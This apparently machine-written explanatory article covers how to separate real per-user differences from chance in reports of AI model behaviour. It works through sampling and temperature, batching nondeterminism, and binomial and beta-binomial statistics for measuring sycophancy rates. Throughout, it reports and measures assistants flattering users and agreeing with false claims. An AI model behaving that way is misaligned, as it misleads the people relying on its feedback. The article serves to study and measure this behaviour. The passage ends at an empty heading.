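# Real differences between users and chance in reports of AI model behavior

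## Why can the same model behave differently for different users?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Companies offer the same model to millions of people, who often describe its behavior very differently. Suppose Ana and Ben both use the same company's assistant to get comments on their writing. Ana says it praises everything she shows it, even drafts she knows are weak. Ben says it is blunt and criticizes his drafts in detail.

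The model may be more likely to flatter Ana than Ben because of how she asks, what it has stored about her, or which version of the service she reaches. Or it may be equally likely to flatter both, and Ana happened to get more flattering answers, just as one of two people tossing the same coin can get more heads. The second explanation is possible because chance affects most of a language model's answers, unlike a pocket calculator's.

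### How a model chooses its words

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model uses the text so far to compute a raw score for each token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

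*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which an assistant handling a refund request has four candidate next tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which the softmax converts to probabilities, giving the lookup 0.637. The computer lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and takes the action whose stretch contains the number. Any number below 0.637 means a lookup. In about one case in five the assistant escalates instead, even though the customer and the request are the same.

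Temperature is a setting that controls how much room the draw has. The software divides every raw score by the temperature T before it applies the softmax, so that the probability of token i, with raw score zᵢ, is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and pushes probability toward the front-runner. A high one evens the probabilities out. For the refund request, Hydari and Iqbal get these chances from the same four scores:

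| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A single token matters mainly because every later token depends on it. If a comment on Ana's draft happens to open with "Lovely", the model generates the rest from text that already contains that word, so more praise is likely to follow. Hydari and Iqbal trace the same effect in AI agents, which use software tools as well as write text. One different token can make an agent escalate instead of looking up an order, and its later steps then build on that action.

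None of this is truly random, because the numbers come from an algorithm. Anyone who fixes the model, the text, the settings, the arithmetic and the algorithm's starting point will get the same answer every time. Users of a commercial service control almost none of these. With some current models, even developers have little control over the draw. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to leave temperature out of requests. Pozo Ramos's reference entry *temperature*, updated in October 2026, says that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

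### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

The formula can't be used at a temperature of exactly zero, because it would divide by zero. Systems that accept a temperature of zero usually pick the highest-scoring token every time. In practice, identical requests often still produce different answers, even though tokens are no longer drawn at random.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, shows that a model can answer the same request differently and explains why. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other eight said "New York City".

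The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, but subtracting first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the order of addition depends partly on the batch size. The token scores for a user's request can therefore shift in their last digits depending on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one scores higher. When Thinking Machines replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The replacements are slower. In a separate test, a batch of work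 that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two versions.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small open model on the same texts twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs matched perfectly. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. But a long answer contains many steps, and one changed token is enough to change the rest of the answer. Before the researchers trained the model to leave wider gaps between the scores of its top candidates, 53.8% of its answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the solo run and the batch.

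*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that such shifts also change the probabilities at ordinary temperatures. Their effect there is probably small compared with that of deliberate random sampling. In the refund example, raising the top score by 0.05 increases the chance of a lookup only from 0.637 to about 0.648.

### Turning a behavior into a yes or a no

An evaluator comparing Ana's experience with Ben's needs something to count. Two behaviors are common in users' reports, and each takes some work to define.

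Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, or flattery. The word comes from an ancient Greek compound of "fig" and "to show" that came to mean insincerity for personal gain (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, 2025). Measurements of sycophancy in language models are based only on the answer, not the motive, but definitions vary. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits a popular one to Sharma and colleagues: a tendency to give answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That definition covers agreeing with a false claim about history but is hard to apply to praise for a weak poem, where there is no fact to get wrong. *PARROT* (2025) uses a wider definition that also includes validating and flattering the user's views.

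Any definition of sycophancy needs a threshold for which answers count. In *SyPS* (2026), an answer counts as sycophantic if it uncritically agrees with, endorses or validates the user's belief or framing. For open-ended answers, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) makes this yes-or-no classification. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rates agreement and flattery separately from 1 to 9. On the flattery scale, 5 means neither critical nor flattering, and any rating above 5 is treated as a sign of sycophancy. A mildly kind comment rated 6 therefore counts. If only ratings above 7 counted, the same comment would not, and the model would appear less sycophantic without having changed.

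Agreement is also hard to interpret, because the user may be right. If every "yes, I agree" counts as sycophancy, the model will seem more sycophantic toward a well-informed user than toward a confused one whom it corrects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes the SycoDrift benchmark, which labels each user's claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is. The grader can then separate fair agreement from agreement with a claim the model should have corrected.

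Reliability means doing a task correctly each time. It is easier to measure when the evaluator sets the task and the test of success beforehand, so that every attempt passes or fails. An assistant that makes the same mistake on every attempt is consistent but unreliable. A change in wording alone is not a failure. Hydari and Iqbal separate differences in phrasing from differences in action. For a refund request, the sensible test is whether the assistant looked up the right order.

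A user's observed rate is the share of their recorded conversations in which the behavior occurred. Their underlying rate is the share in which it would occur over the long run if conditions stayed the same. If Ana has ten conversations on record and the assistant flattered her in four, her observed rate is 40%. Nobody can see her underlying rate. It might also be 40%, or it might be 20%, with chance producing more flattery than usual in these ten conversations.

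Sampling luck is a difference in observed rates that arises only because answers are random draws. Either Ana's and Ben's underlying rates differ, or their underlying rates are equal and the observed rates differ only through sampling luck. A mixture of the two is also possible, and probably common.

### What can make the odds differ

The underlying rate of a behavior is specific to a user in a particular situation, so anything that carries over between that user's conversations can change it.

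The most obvious possible reason is that users ask for different things and word their requests differently. Ana might end her requests with "This is a good paper, right?", which invites the model to agree, while Ben asks for the three weakest passages, which leaves it no claim to agree with. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studies such tag questions across 106 language models. Subject matter has a similar effect, since someone who mostly wants sums checked gives a model fewer chances to flatter than someone who wants to know who was right in a quarrel.

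User context is what the model receives about a person besides the current question. It can include earlier conversation, a stored memory profile or the user's standing instructions. If Ana once mentioned that harsh criticism makes her stop writing, and the assistant saved a note of it, the model receives that note with every later request she makes. Ana and Ben can then type the same sentence and still send the model different texts. Hydari and Iqbal point out that running an agent again does not repeat the same request if the memory or the retrieved documents have changed.

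People also reach a model through different deployments, meaning the product and serving setup around it: its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), settings, software version and hardware. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that users of deployed systems always interact with this whole setup, never with the model alone. If Ben's employer has set up the assistant as a stern editor, it will respond to him differently from the way the public app responds to Ana. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses a similar contrast, comparing the same models' answers as a generic assistant with their answers under personas written into the system prompt.

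Other parts of the deployment are harder for a user to notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) adds that a provider can change batching, safety layers or request routing while the version stays fixed. If Claude Fable 5.2's safety filters decline a request, Anthropic lets developers send it to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 instead, so two people who think they are using Fable 5.2 may be reading answers from different models. Faults in the serving software can also affect only some users.

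Hardware can cause either chance variation or a real difference between users. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips, as well as the batch size, can change a model's answers significantly. If Ana's requests go to a different machine each time, the effect on her is chance, but if her account always uses the same older machines, the effect is present in every conversation and is part of her underlying rate.

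A third possible explanation is that Ana and Ben received the same kind of comments but judged them differently, with Ana seeing flattery where Ben saw good manners. Batzner and colleagues found that research on sycophancy does not test how people perceive it, so published rates may not match what users would report.

### Why the distinction matters

Suppose a company finds that its assistant flatters users in 5% of conversations. The model could be flattering everyone occasionally, or it could be flattering one user in ten in half of their conversations and never flattering the rest. In the second case, the flattered users have a serious problem that can't be seen from the average. A general change to the model might suit the first case, but in the second the company would need to find out what those users have in common.

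The opposite mistake is to see a pattern where there is only chance. Haase and colleagues point out that with one answer per prompt, a difference between two prompts could come entirely from sampling. The same is true when comparing one conversation each from two users. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists unstable benchmarks and unreliable comparisons between models among the results of treating a model as if it always gave the same answer. If a handful of customers in one city complain of flattery in the same week purely by chance, a company's engineers may spend days searching for a fault that does not exist, or withdraw an update that did no harm.

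## How much would users' experiences differ by luck alone?

An evaluator can calculate how much users' experiences would differ by chance alone, then compare real records with the result. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations with the same assistant, which has a 20% chance of being sycophantic in each conversation. The underlying rate is the same for every user, so any difference between their observed rates is due to chance.

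The 20% is an assumption, but published rates are similar. Willison (2026) quotes a study in which Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Equal odds, unequal records

A user has a 0.8 chance of seeing no sycophancy in one conversation. The chance of seeing none in ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, so about 107 of the 1,000 users never see it.

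Other counts take one more step, because the sycophantic conversations can fall in different places. Take a user who meets exactly two. Any particular arrangement, such as the third and the eighth, has a probability of 0.2² × 0.8⁸ = 0.0067. There are 45 ways to place two conversations among ten, so the total is 45 × 0.0067, or about 0.302. For k sycophantic conversations out of n, with an underlying rate p, the same reasoning gives the binomial distribution:

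P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The part in square brackets counts the arrangements. For the 1,000 users the formula gives:

| Sycophantic conversations out of ten | Probability | Expected number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 107 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 268 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 302 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 201 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 88 |
| 5 or more | 0.033 | 33 |

About 33 users meet sycophancy in at least half of their conversations. They would probably call the assistant a flatterer, which would puzzle the 107 users who never saw it flatter anyone. Ana's record of four in ten is not unusual, since about 121 users would have a record as bad or worse. If Ana and Ben were two of these users picked at random, their counts would differ by three or more about 16% of the time.

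The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. If a conversation scores 1 when it is sycophantic and 0 when it is not, the average score is 0.2. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, the same as p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so the total over ten conversations has a variance of 1.6. Dividing the total by ten to get a rate divides the variance by 100, which leaves 0.016. The square root is 0.126, so observed rates have a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points even though every underlying rate is exactly 20%.

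### Longer and shorter records

If users' experiences differ by luck alone, the standard deviation of their observed rates is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability of the behavior in each conversation and n is the number of conversations per user. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many conversations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for the uncertainty of a model's score on a test with right and wrong answers.

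| Conversations per user | Standard deviation of observed rates | Users who never see it | Users who see it at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.231 | 512 | 104 |
| 10 | 0.126 | 107 | 33 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |

If each user has three conversations, about half of the 1,000 users never see sycophancy and about eight see it in all three. If each has 100 conversations, about 967 users see it in 12% to 28% of them.

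Ranking real users can be misleading because their records differ greatly in length. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes a map of kidney cancer in the United States on which the counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest were both mostly rural. Someone who saw only the low rates might have credited clean living, but small populations produce extreme rates in both directions. If half of the 1,000 users had three conversations and half had 100, practically everyone at 0% or above 50% would be a user with only three.

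Exact binomial probabilities avoid the errors that a bell curve introduces when each user has few conversations. A bell curve would put 95% of users within two standard deviations of the average. For ten conversations that range runs from −5% to 45%, and no rate can be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of small evaluations in which error bars based on the bell curve were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, 95% error bars contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Someone who used this method to estimate p from a record with no sycophancy would get an error bar of zero width, and would conclude that 107 users in the example are immune.

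### Why bad runs are common

Users also notice the order of their conversations. Even when answers are independent, three sycophantic ones in a row occur quite often, and such runs feel like a change in the assistant.

Villarino (2008), in *The Probability of a Run*, gives an exact method. Let zₙ be the probability that n conversations contain no run of r sycophantic ones. A first run can end at conversation n + 1 only if the last r conversations were sycophantic, the one before them was not, and no run occurred earlier. Subtracting that possibility gives

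zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − (1 − p) pʳ zₙ₋ᵣ

If each conversation has a 20% chance of being sycophantic, the recurrence gives a user with ten conversations a 27% chance of two sycophantic ones in a row and a 5% chance of three in a row. Over 100 conversations, the chance of three in a row rises to 47%.

Multiplying 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 gives 0.8%, which is the chance of a run in three particular conversations that the user named beforehand. This makes the evidence that something has changed look stronger than it is, because the user actually searched a whole history for anything striking, and the run could have started almost anywhere in it. Searching across many people increases the chance further. Five in a row has a probability of one in 3,125 for five conversations named beforehand, but there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 1,000 users gets such a run within ten conversations, and that user may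 well be the one who posts about it.

The same mistake is easy to make outside AI. *Long Run Predictions* (Schilling, 1994) discusses a night in 1913 when a roulette wheel at Monte Carlo came up black 26 times in a row. The odds against 26 specified spins all landing on the same color, whether red or black, are about 68 million to one. But Schilling estimated that honest wheels had been spun half a billion times in all, and the longest run of one color in that many spins should be about 27.

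A streak noticed afterwards can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it takes new conversations. If Ana gets three flattering answers and then decides to count only the next ten, the binomial table applies to her count. At an underlying rate of 20%, five or more flattering answers in those ten would be a mild surprise, with a probability of 3.3%.

Looking back through a log for "sycophancy that follows sycophancy" is biased in a less obvious way. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that in a finite series of independent draws, the share of hits among draws right after a hit is on average lower than the true rate. For example, if a fair coin is tossed three times, six of the eight possible sequences have a toss that follows a head. The share of heads on those tosses is 0 in three of the sequences, 1 in two and ½ in one, which averages 5/12 instead of ½.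 The average is low because sequences with two such tosses tend to have more heads but count no more than sequences with one. For users with ten conversations and a 20% rate of sycophancy, the average share is about 14%, so someone who expects 20% could miss real streakiness.

In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared basketball players' shots after hits and after misses, and concluded that the "hot hand" was an illusion. According to Miller and Sanjurjo, the researchers missed a bias in this comparison. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for it, they found significant streaks in the same data.

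### What the calculation assumes

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out when yes-or-no outcomes can be treated like coin tosses. Each test must be an independent draw from the same pattern of use, the system must stay fixed and be reset between tests, and the method for detecting failures must be accurate. For the 1,000 users, this means that their outcomes must be independent, their odds of failure must be equal, and failures must be counted correctly.

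Independence fails if one conversation affects the next, for instance through a memory feature. Suppose the chance of a sycophantic conversation is 40% after another sycophantic one and 15% after any other. The average is still 20%, and the same rule applies to every user. Yet about 185 users would never see the behavior, up from 107, and the standard deviation would rise from 0.126 to 0.159. A wide spread alone therefore doesn't show that users have different underlying rates. The order of the conversations can help tell the two explanations apart, because this dependence bunches sycophantic conversations together within a user's log.

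Different users' conversations can also depend on each other. Zhao notes that requests may be affected by the same incident or share a cache or serving route. A faulty update would make many people's bad conversations fall on the same dates, so 10,000 conversations would carry much less information than 10,000 independent ones. Miller measured a similar effect on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the score's uncertainty.

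Users don't have equal odds if they differ in what they ask or how they ask it. Wording alone can matter. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), two answers from a small open model differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the same question was repeated and 17.2% of the time when it was reworded. If all users draw their requests at random from the same mix, each conversation still has a 20% chance overall, so the calculation holds. It fails when the mixes differ. If half the users had an underlying rate of 5% and half had 35%, about 306 would never see sycophancy and about 124 would see it at least half the time. Both counts would be higher than with equal odds, and users who saw sycophancy often would tend to see it often again in their next ten conversations.

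Counting errors are harder to see in the totals. Suppose an LLM judge catches 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. With a true rate of 20%, it flags 16% of all conversations correctly and 4% wrongly. The total of 20% matches the true rate, although one flag in five is a mistake. The spread between users also matches what luck alone would produce. Only regrading a sample of conversations, preferably by people who can't see the judge's verdicts, would expose the errors. If the judge makes more mistakes with some users, perhaps because it mistakes their friendly style for flattery, the spread widens even though the model treats everyone alike. Regrading would then find more mistakes in those users' conversations.

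### When a match with luck proves little

Records that fit the binomial table may still come from users with unequal odds. Suppose half the users encounter sycophancy at an underlying rate of 15% and half at 25%, which is two-thirds more often. With ten conversations each, the standard deviation of observed rates is 0.135, against 0.126 for luck alone. In a sample of 50 users, chance typically moves the measured standard deviation by about 0.013, which is more than the difference between those two values. An evaluator with that sample would usually find no evidence against the luck-only model. With 100 conversations per user, the difference is much clearer, with a standard deviation of 0.064 against 0.040 for luck alone.

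The basketball dispute had the same problem. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) reexamined four shooting experiments and concluded that they were too small to detect realistic amounts of streakiness. In the 1985 data, only one of the 26 shooters departed clearly from chance. He made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 of 18. For the other 25, the data could not distinguish a constant chance of scoring from moderate streakiness.

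With only one conversation per user, even a huge sample can't show whether users' experiences differ by luck or because the assistant consistently treats them differently. If 200 of 1,000 people report sycophancy, the data look the same whether everyone had a 20% chance of it or the assistant always flatters those 200 and nobody else. For its guidance study, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Such a sample can estimate an average rate very precisely, but researchers need a second conversation from the same person to begin to tell luck from a lasting difference.

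## How is the spread between users split into luck and real difference?

If every user has at least two conversations on record, an evaluator can estimate how much of the spread in observed rates comes from sampling luck and how much from differences in underlying rates. The estimate describes the whole group, so a company can learn from it that its assistant flatters some users far more than others, but not which users they are.

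### Adding up two kinds of variance

Suppose the average underlying rate across all users is 20% and Ana's is 30%. She encounters sycophancy in four of ten conversations, so her observed rate is 40%, which is 20 percentage points above the average. Ten of those points are a real difference and ten are luck.

Every user's record splits in the same way. Let r be a user's observed rate, p the user's underlying rate and μ the average underlying rate:

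r − μ = (p − μ) + (r − p)

The variance of observed rates is the average of (r − μ)² over all users. Squaring the right-hand side gives (p − μ)², (r − p)² and a cross term, 2(p − μ)(r − p). The cross term averages zero, because luck averages zero among users with any particular underlying rate, high or low. The average of (p − μ)² is the between-user variance. The average of (r − p)² is the variance due to luck, which for one user with n independent conversations is p(1 − p)/n. This leaves

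variance of r = between-user variance + average of p(1 − p)/n

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies it to tests of language models, with questions in place of users. A model's scores vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the model answers the same question differently each time.

When all 1,000 users had an underlying rate of exactly 20%, the between-user variance was zero and luck contributed 0.16/10 = 0.016. Suppose instead that underlying rates average 20% but differ between users, with a between-user variance of 0.016. The average of p(1 − p) equals μ(1 − μ) minus the between-user variance, so it falls from 0.16 to 0.16 − 0.016 = 0.144. With ten conversations each, luck contributes 0.0144 and the variance of observed rates is 0.016 + 0.0144 = 0.0304. The standard deviation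 is 0.126 for underlying rates and 0.174 for observed rates.

### The intraclass correlation

A between-user variance of 0.016 means little by itself, because the largest possible value depends on the average. With an average of 20%, the maximum is 0.16, which occurs if the assistant always flatters 200 of the users and never flatters the other 800. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the between-user variance as a share of this maximum:

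ρ = between-user variance / [μ(1 − μ)]

In the example ρ is 0.016/0.16 = 0.1. If all users had the same underlying rate, it would be 0.

ρ gets its name because it is also the correlation between any two conversations of the same user, each scored 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if not. In the example, learning that one of a user's conversations was sycophantic raises the chance for another from 20% to 28%, and learning that it was not lowers the chance to 18%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses the same formula for a model's repeated attempts at a mathematics problem, where ρ measures how much the attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together.

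A ρ of 0.1 sounds small, and in a single conversation it is. But luck averages out over a long record and a real difference does not:

| Conversations per user | Between-user variance | Luck variance | Variance of observed rates | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.064 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.0144 | 0.0304 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.00144 | 0.01744 | 92% |

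The value of ρ depends on both the model and the group of users. The same assistant could have a ρ near zero among the staff of one company, who all use it for similar work, and a much higher ρ among the general public.

### How many users have a high underlying rate?

A company will also want to know how many users meet sycophancy most of the time. The variance isn't enough to answer this, because it doesn't determine the shape of the distribution. The usual choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and Bay and Yearick show that underlying rates drawn from it have ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). A ρ of 0.1 therefore requires α + β = 9, and with an average of 20%, α is 1.8 and β is 7.2.

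The curve for Beta(1.8, 7.2) peaks at about 11% and has a long tail to the right. By numerical integration, 2.45% of its area lies above 0.5, so about 25 of the 1,000 users would have an underlying rate above 50%.

The beta-binomial model adds luck to this picture. It draws an underlying rate for each user from the beta distribution, then draws the user's n conversations at that rate. The probability of k sycophantic conversations is

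P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B(a, b) is the integral of xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. For k = 0 the formula reduces to a simple product. The chance that a user's first conversation is free of sycophancy is 7.2/9. If it is, the chance for the second is 8.2/10, then 9.2/11, and so on, because each clean conversation makes it more likely that this user has a low underlying rate. Ten such fractions multiply to 0.220. For the 1,000 users the model gives:

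| Sycophantic conversations out of ten | Expected users, luck alone | Expected users, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 220 |
| 1 | 268 | 244 |
| 2 | 302 | 203 |
| 3 | 201 | 145 |
| 4 | 88 | 92 |
| 5 or more | 33 | 96 |

The number of users who never see sycophancy doubles, and the number who see it at least half the time almost triples, to 96. At most about 25 of those 96 have an underlying rate above one half, so bad luck still led most of them to see sycophancy more often than they would in the long run.

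Researchers use the same model for other repeated yes-or-no data. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies it to LLM judges that grade each item several times, because the judges repeatedly make the same mistake on some items. When ρ is 0, the model becomes the ordinary binomial.

The figure of 25 users depends heavily on the choice of a beta curve. If half the users had an underlying rate of 7.4% and half had 32.6%, the average would still be 20% and ρ would still be 0.1, but nobody would have a rate above one half. If one user in ten had a rate of 58% and the rest had 16%, the average and ρ would again be the same, but 100 users would be above one half. Two conversations per user are not enough for any analysis to distinguish these cases, because they provide information only about the average and variance of the underlying rates. Longer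 records provide more information about the shape of the distribution.

### Estimating the real part

In practice an evaluator has only observed rates and must estimate the luck variance from them. The obvious way is to put each user's observed rate r in place of p and calculate r(1 − r)/n. The result is too small on average. In the extreme case of one conversation, r is either 0 or 1, so r(1 − r) is always zero, as if luck had played no part. With n conversations, r(1 − r) averages (n − 1)/n times the true p(1 − p), and dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects for this. If s² is the variance of observed rates in the sample, the estimate is

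between-user variance ≈ s² − average of r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

This is a moment estimator, which sets averages in the data equal to the averages the theory predicts and solves for the unknown. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use it to separate luck from difficulty in 16 models' attempts at 99 programming problems. In the 1,000-user example, s² should be close to 0.0304 and r(1 − r) should average about 0.1296. Dividing 0.1296 by nine gives 0.0144, and subtracting that from 0.0304 leaves 0.016, the correct answer.

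The correction matters most when each user has few conversations. With three conversations per user, dividing by n would give an estimate of 0.032, twice the true value. Sampling more users would not help, since the formula makes the same error for each of them. Wang tested the correction on two models' answers to 500 mathematics problems, using five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimate of the real variance was typically off by about 70%, even in resampled sets of 2,000 questions.

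The estimate can be negative, even though a variance can't, because it is s² minus the estimated luck variance, and both numbers are uncertain. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes this as a standard fact about estimates of this kind. The estimate is negative when chance makes users' records so alike that s² is smaller than the estimated luck variance. When all underlying rates are equal, this happens in about half of samples.

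The estimate can also be negative when users really differ. In the earlier example of 50 users with ten conversations each, half at an underlying rate of 15% and half at 25%, the true between-user variance is 0.0025, but the estimate will be negative about one time in four. A negative estimate therefore means that the sample shows no sign of real differences, which may be absent or just too small for this sample to reveal.

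*An alternative measure for quantifying the heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (2024) traces the method to work by Cochran in 1939 and notes that analysts often replace a negative value with zero. This is sensible when reporting one estimate, but it makes the average of many estimates too high. If 20 teams each studied a group of users with identical underlying rates, about half would get a negative estimate. Replacing those with zero would make the average positive even though there is no real difference between the users.

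A strongly negative estimate from a large sample needs another explanation. Differences in underlying rates can only add to the spread, so something must be making each user's conversations unlike one another. A memory feature could do this if it recorded that the last answer was too flattering and made the next one stricter.

### Testing for more spread than luck allows

Before interpreting an estimate, an evaluator may want to know whether luck alone could have produced the spread. The dispersion test compares the two. If a user has k sycophantic conversations out of n, and r̄ is the rate across all conversations, the statistic is

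X² = sum over users of (k − n r̄)² / [n r̄ (1 − r̄)]

Each term in X² compares a user's squared distance from the expected count with the squared distance that luck would produce on average. If luck is the only source of spread, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, where N is the number of users, and its average is about N − 1. When all records are equally long, X² is N − 1 times the ratio of the observed variance to the luck-only variance. Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, showed that the best large-sample test for detecting beta-binomial spread is closely related to the test based on X².

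Suppose an evaluator has ten conversations from each of 40 users. With luck alone, X² would average 39 and would exceed 54.6 only 5% of the time. If ρ is 0.1, the observed variance is 1.9 times as large (0.0304 instead of 0.016), so X² should average about 39 × 1.9 = 74 and would exceed 54.6 roughly nine times in ten.

When the difference is smaller, with underlying rates of 15% and 25%, the expected statistic for the same 40 users is only 44.5, and the test would usually fail to detect the difference. With 100 conversations per user, the expected statistic is about 99.

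A high X² shows that ρ is probably above zero, but it is a poor guide to how large ρ is, because it also grows with the number of users and the length of their records. When records are equally long, an evaluator can convert it into an approximate estimate:

ρ ≈ [X²/(N − 1) − 1] / (n − 1)

A statistic of 74 gives (1.9 − 1)/9 = 0.1. The threshold of 54.6 corresponds to 0.044, so with 40 users and ten conversations each, the test can't distinguish estimates below 0.044 from luck. For rare behaviors, the chi-square threshold becomes inaccurate because most users have a count of zero. The evaluator can instead simulate many groups of users with identical underlying rates and see how often their X² is at least as large as the observed one.

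Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a drug works better for some patients than for others. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (John, Bang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a study of 23 people with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. Each person completed three to six pairs of treatment periods, taking the drug in one period of each pair and a placebo in the other. Patients did better on the drug in 52 of the 77 pairs. Seven patients did better on it in every pair, and one did not do better on it in any of three pairs. This spread looks like strong evidence that patients respond differently.

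The dispersion test does not support that conclusion. X² is 27.2 for these 23 patients. Luck alone would give 22 on average, and the 5% threshold is 33.9. John and colleagues estimated ρ in six ways and got values from 0.04 to 0.19, with standard errors of at least 0.12. All six 95% intervals included zero. The patients may well differ, but three or four yes-or-no outcomes each are too few to show it. In simulations with 30 patients and two to four outcomes each, the most common estimator had a standard error of 0.11 even when the true ρ was only 0.01. A study of 30 users with a few conversations each would be just as uncertain.

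### Why pooling conversations gives false precision

If users differ, pooling all 10,000 conversations and ignoring which user each came from underestimates the standard error of the average rate. The binomial formula gives √(0.16/10,000), or 0.40 percentage points. The true standard error is larger because conversations from the same user partly repeat the same information, much as ten members of one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers would.

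The size of the error follows from the law of total variance. The between-user variance is ρμ(1 − μ) and the luck variance is (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ)/n. Adding them gives

variance of r = [μ(1 − μ)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance that luck alone would produce. The second is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation between a user's conversations multiplies that variance. With ten conversations per user and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The true standard error of the average is therefore 0.55 percentage points, and the 10,000 conversations estimate the average only as precisely as 5,263 independent ones would.

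Collecting more conversations from the same people soon stops helping. With 100 conversations per user, the design effect is 10.9, so 100,000 conversations give about as much information as 9,170 independent ones. Bay and Yearick show that a group of correlated observations never counts for more than 1/ρ independent ones, however large the group, which is ten per user in this example. In published tests where a model attempted each mathematics problem 10,000 times, they found that the 10,000 attempts at each problem gave about as much information about the model's average score as two independent attempts, because problems differed so much in difficulty.

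The correct standard error also depends on which users the evaluator wants to describe. The standard error of 0.55 points applies to a wider population from which the 1,000 users were randomly sampled. If the evaluator wants to describe only these 1,000 users, luck is the only source of uncertainty, because no users were left out. The standard error is then √(0.144/10,000), or 0.38 points, slightly less than the pooled figure.

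Both errors can be much larger when ρ is high. Zhou and colleagues ran each of their 99 programming problems five times and found that the pooled intervals were typically about half the correct width for predicting scores on new problems, and about twice the correct width for describing the 99 problems in the test. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking of 16 models were too close to separate.

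### One report per user reveals nothing about the spread

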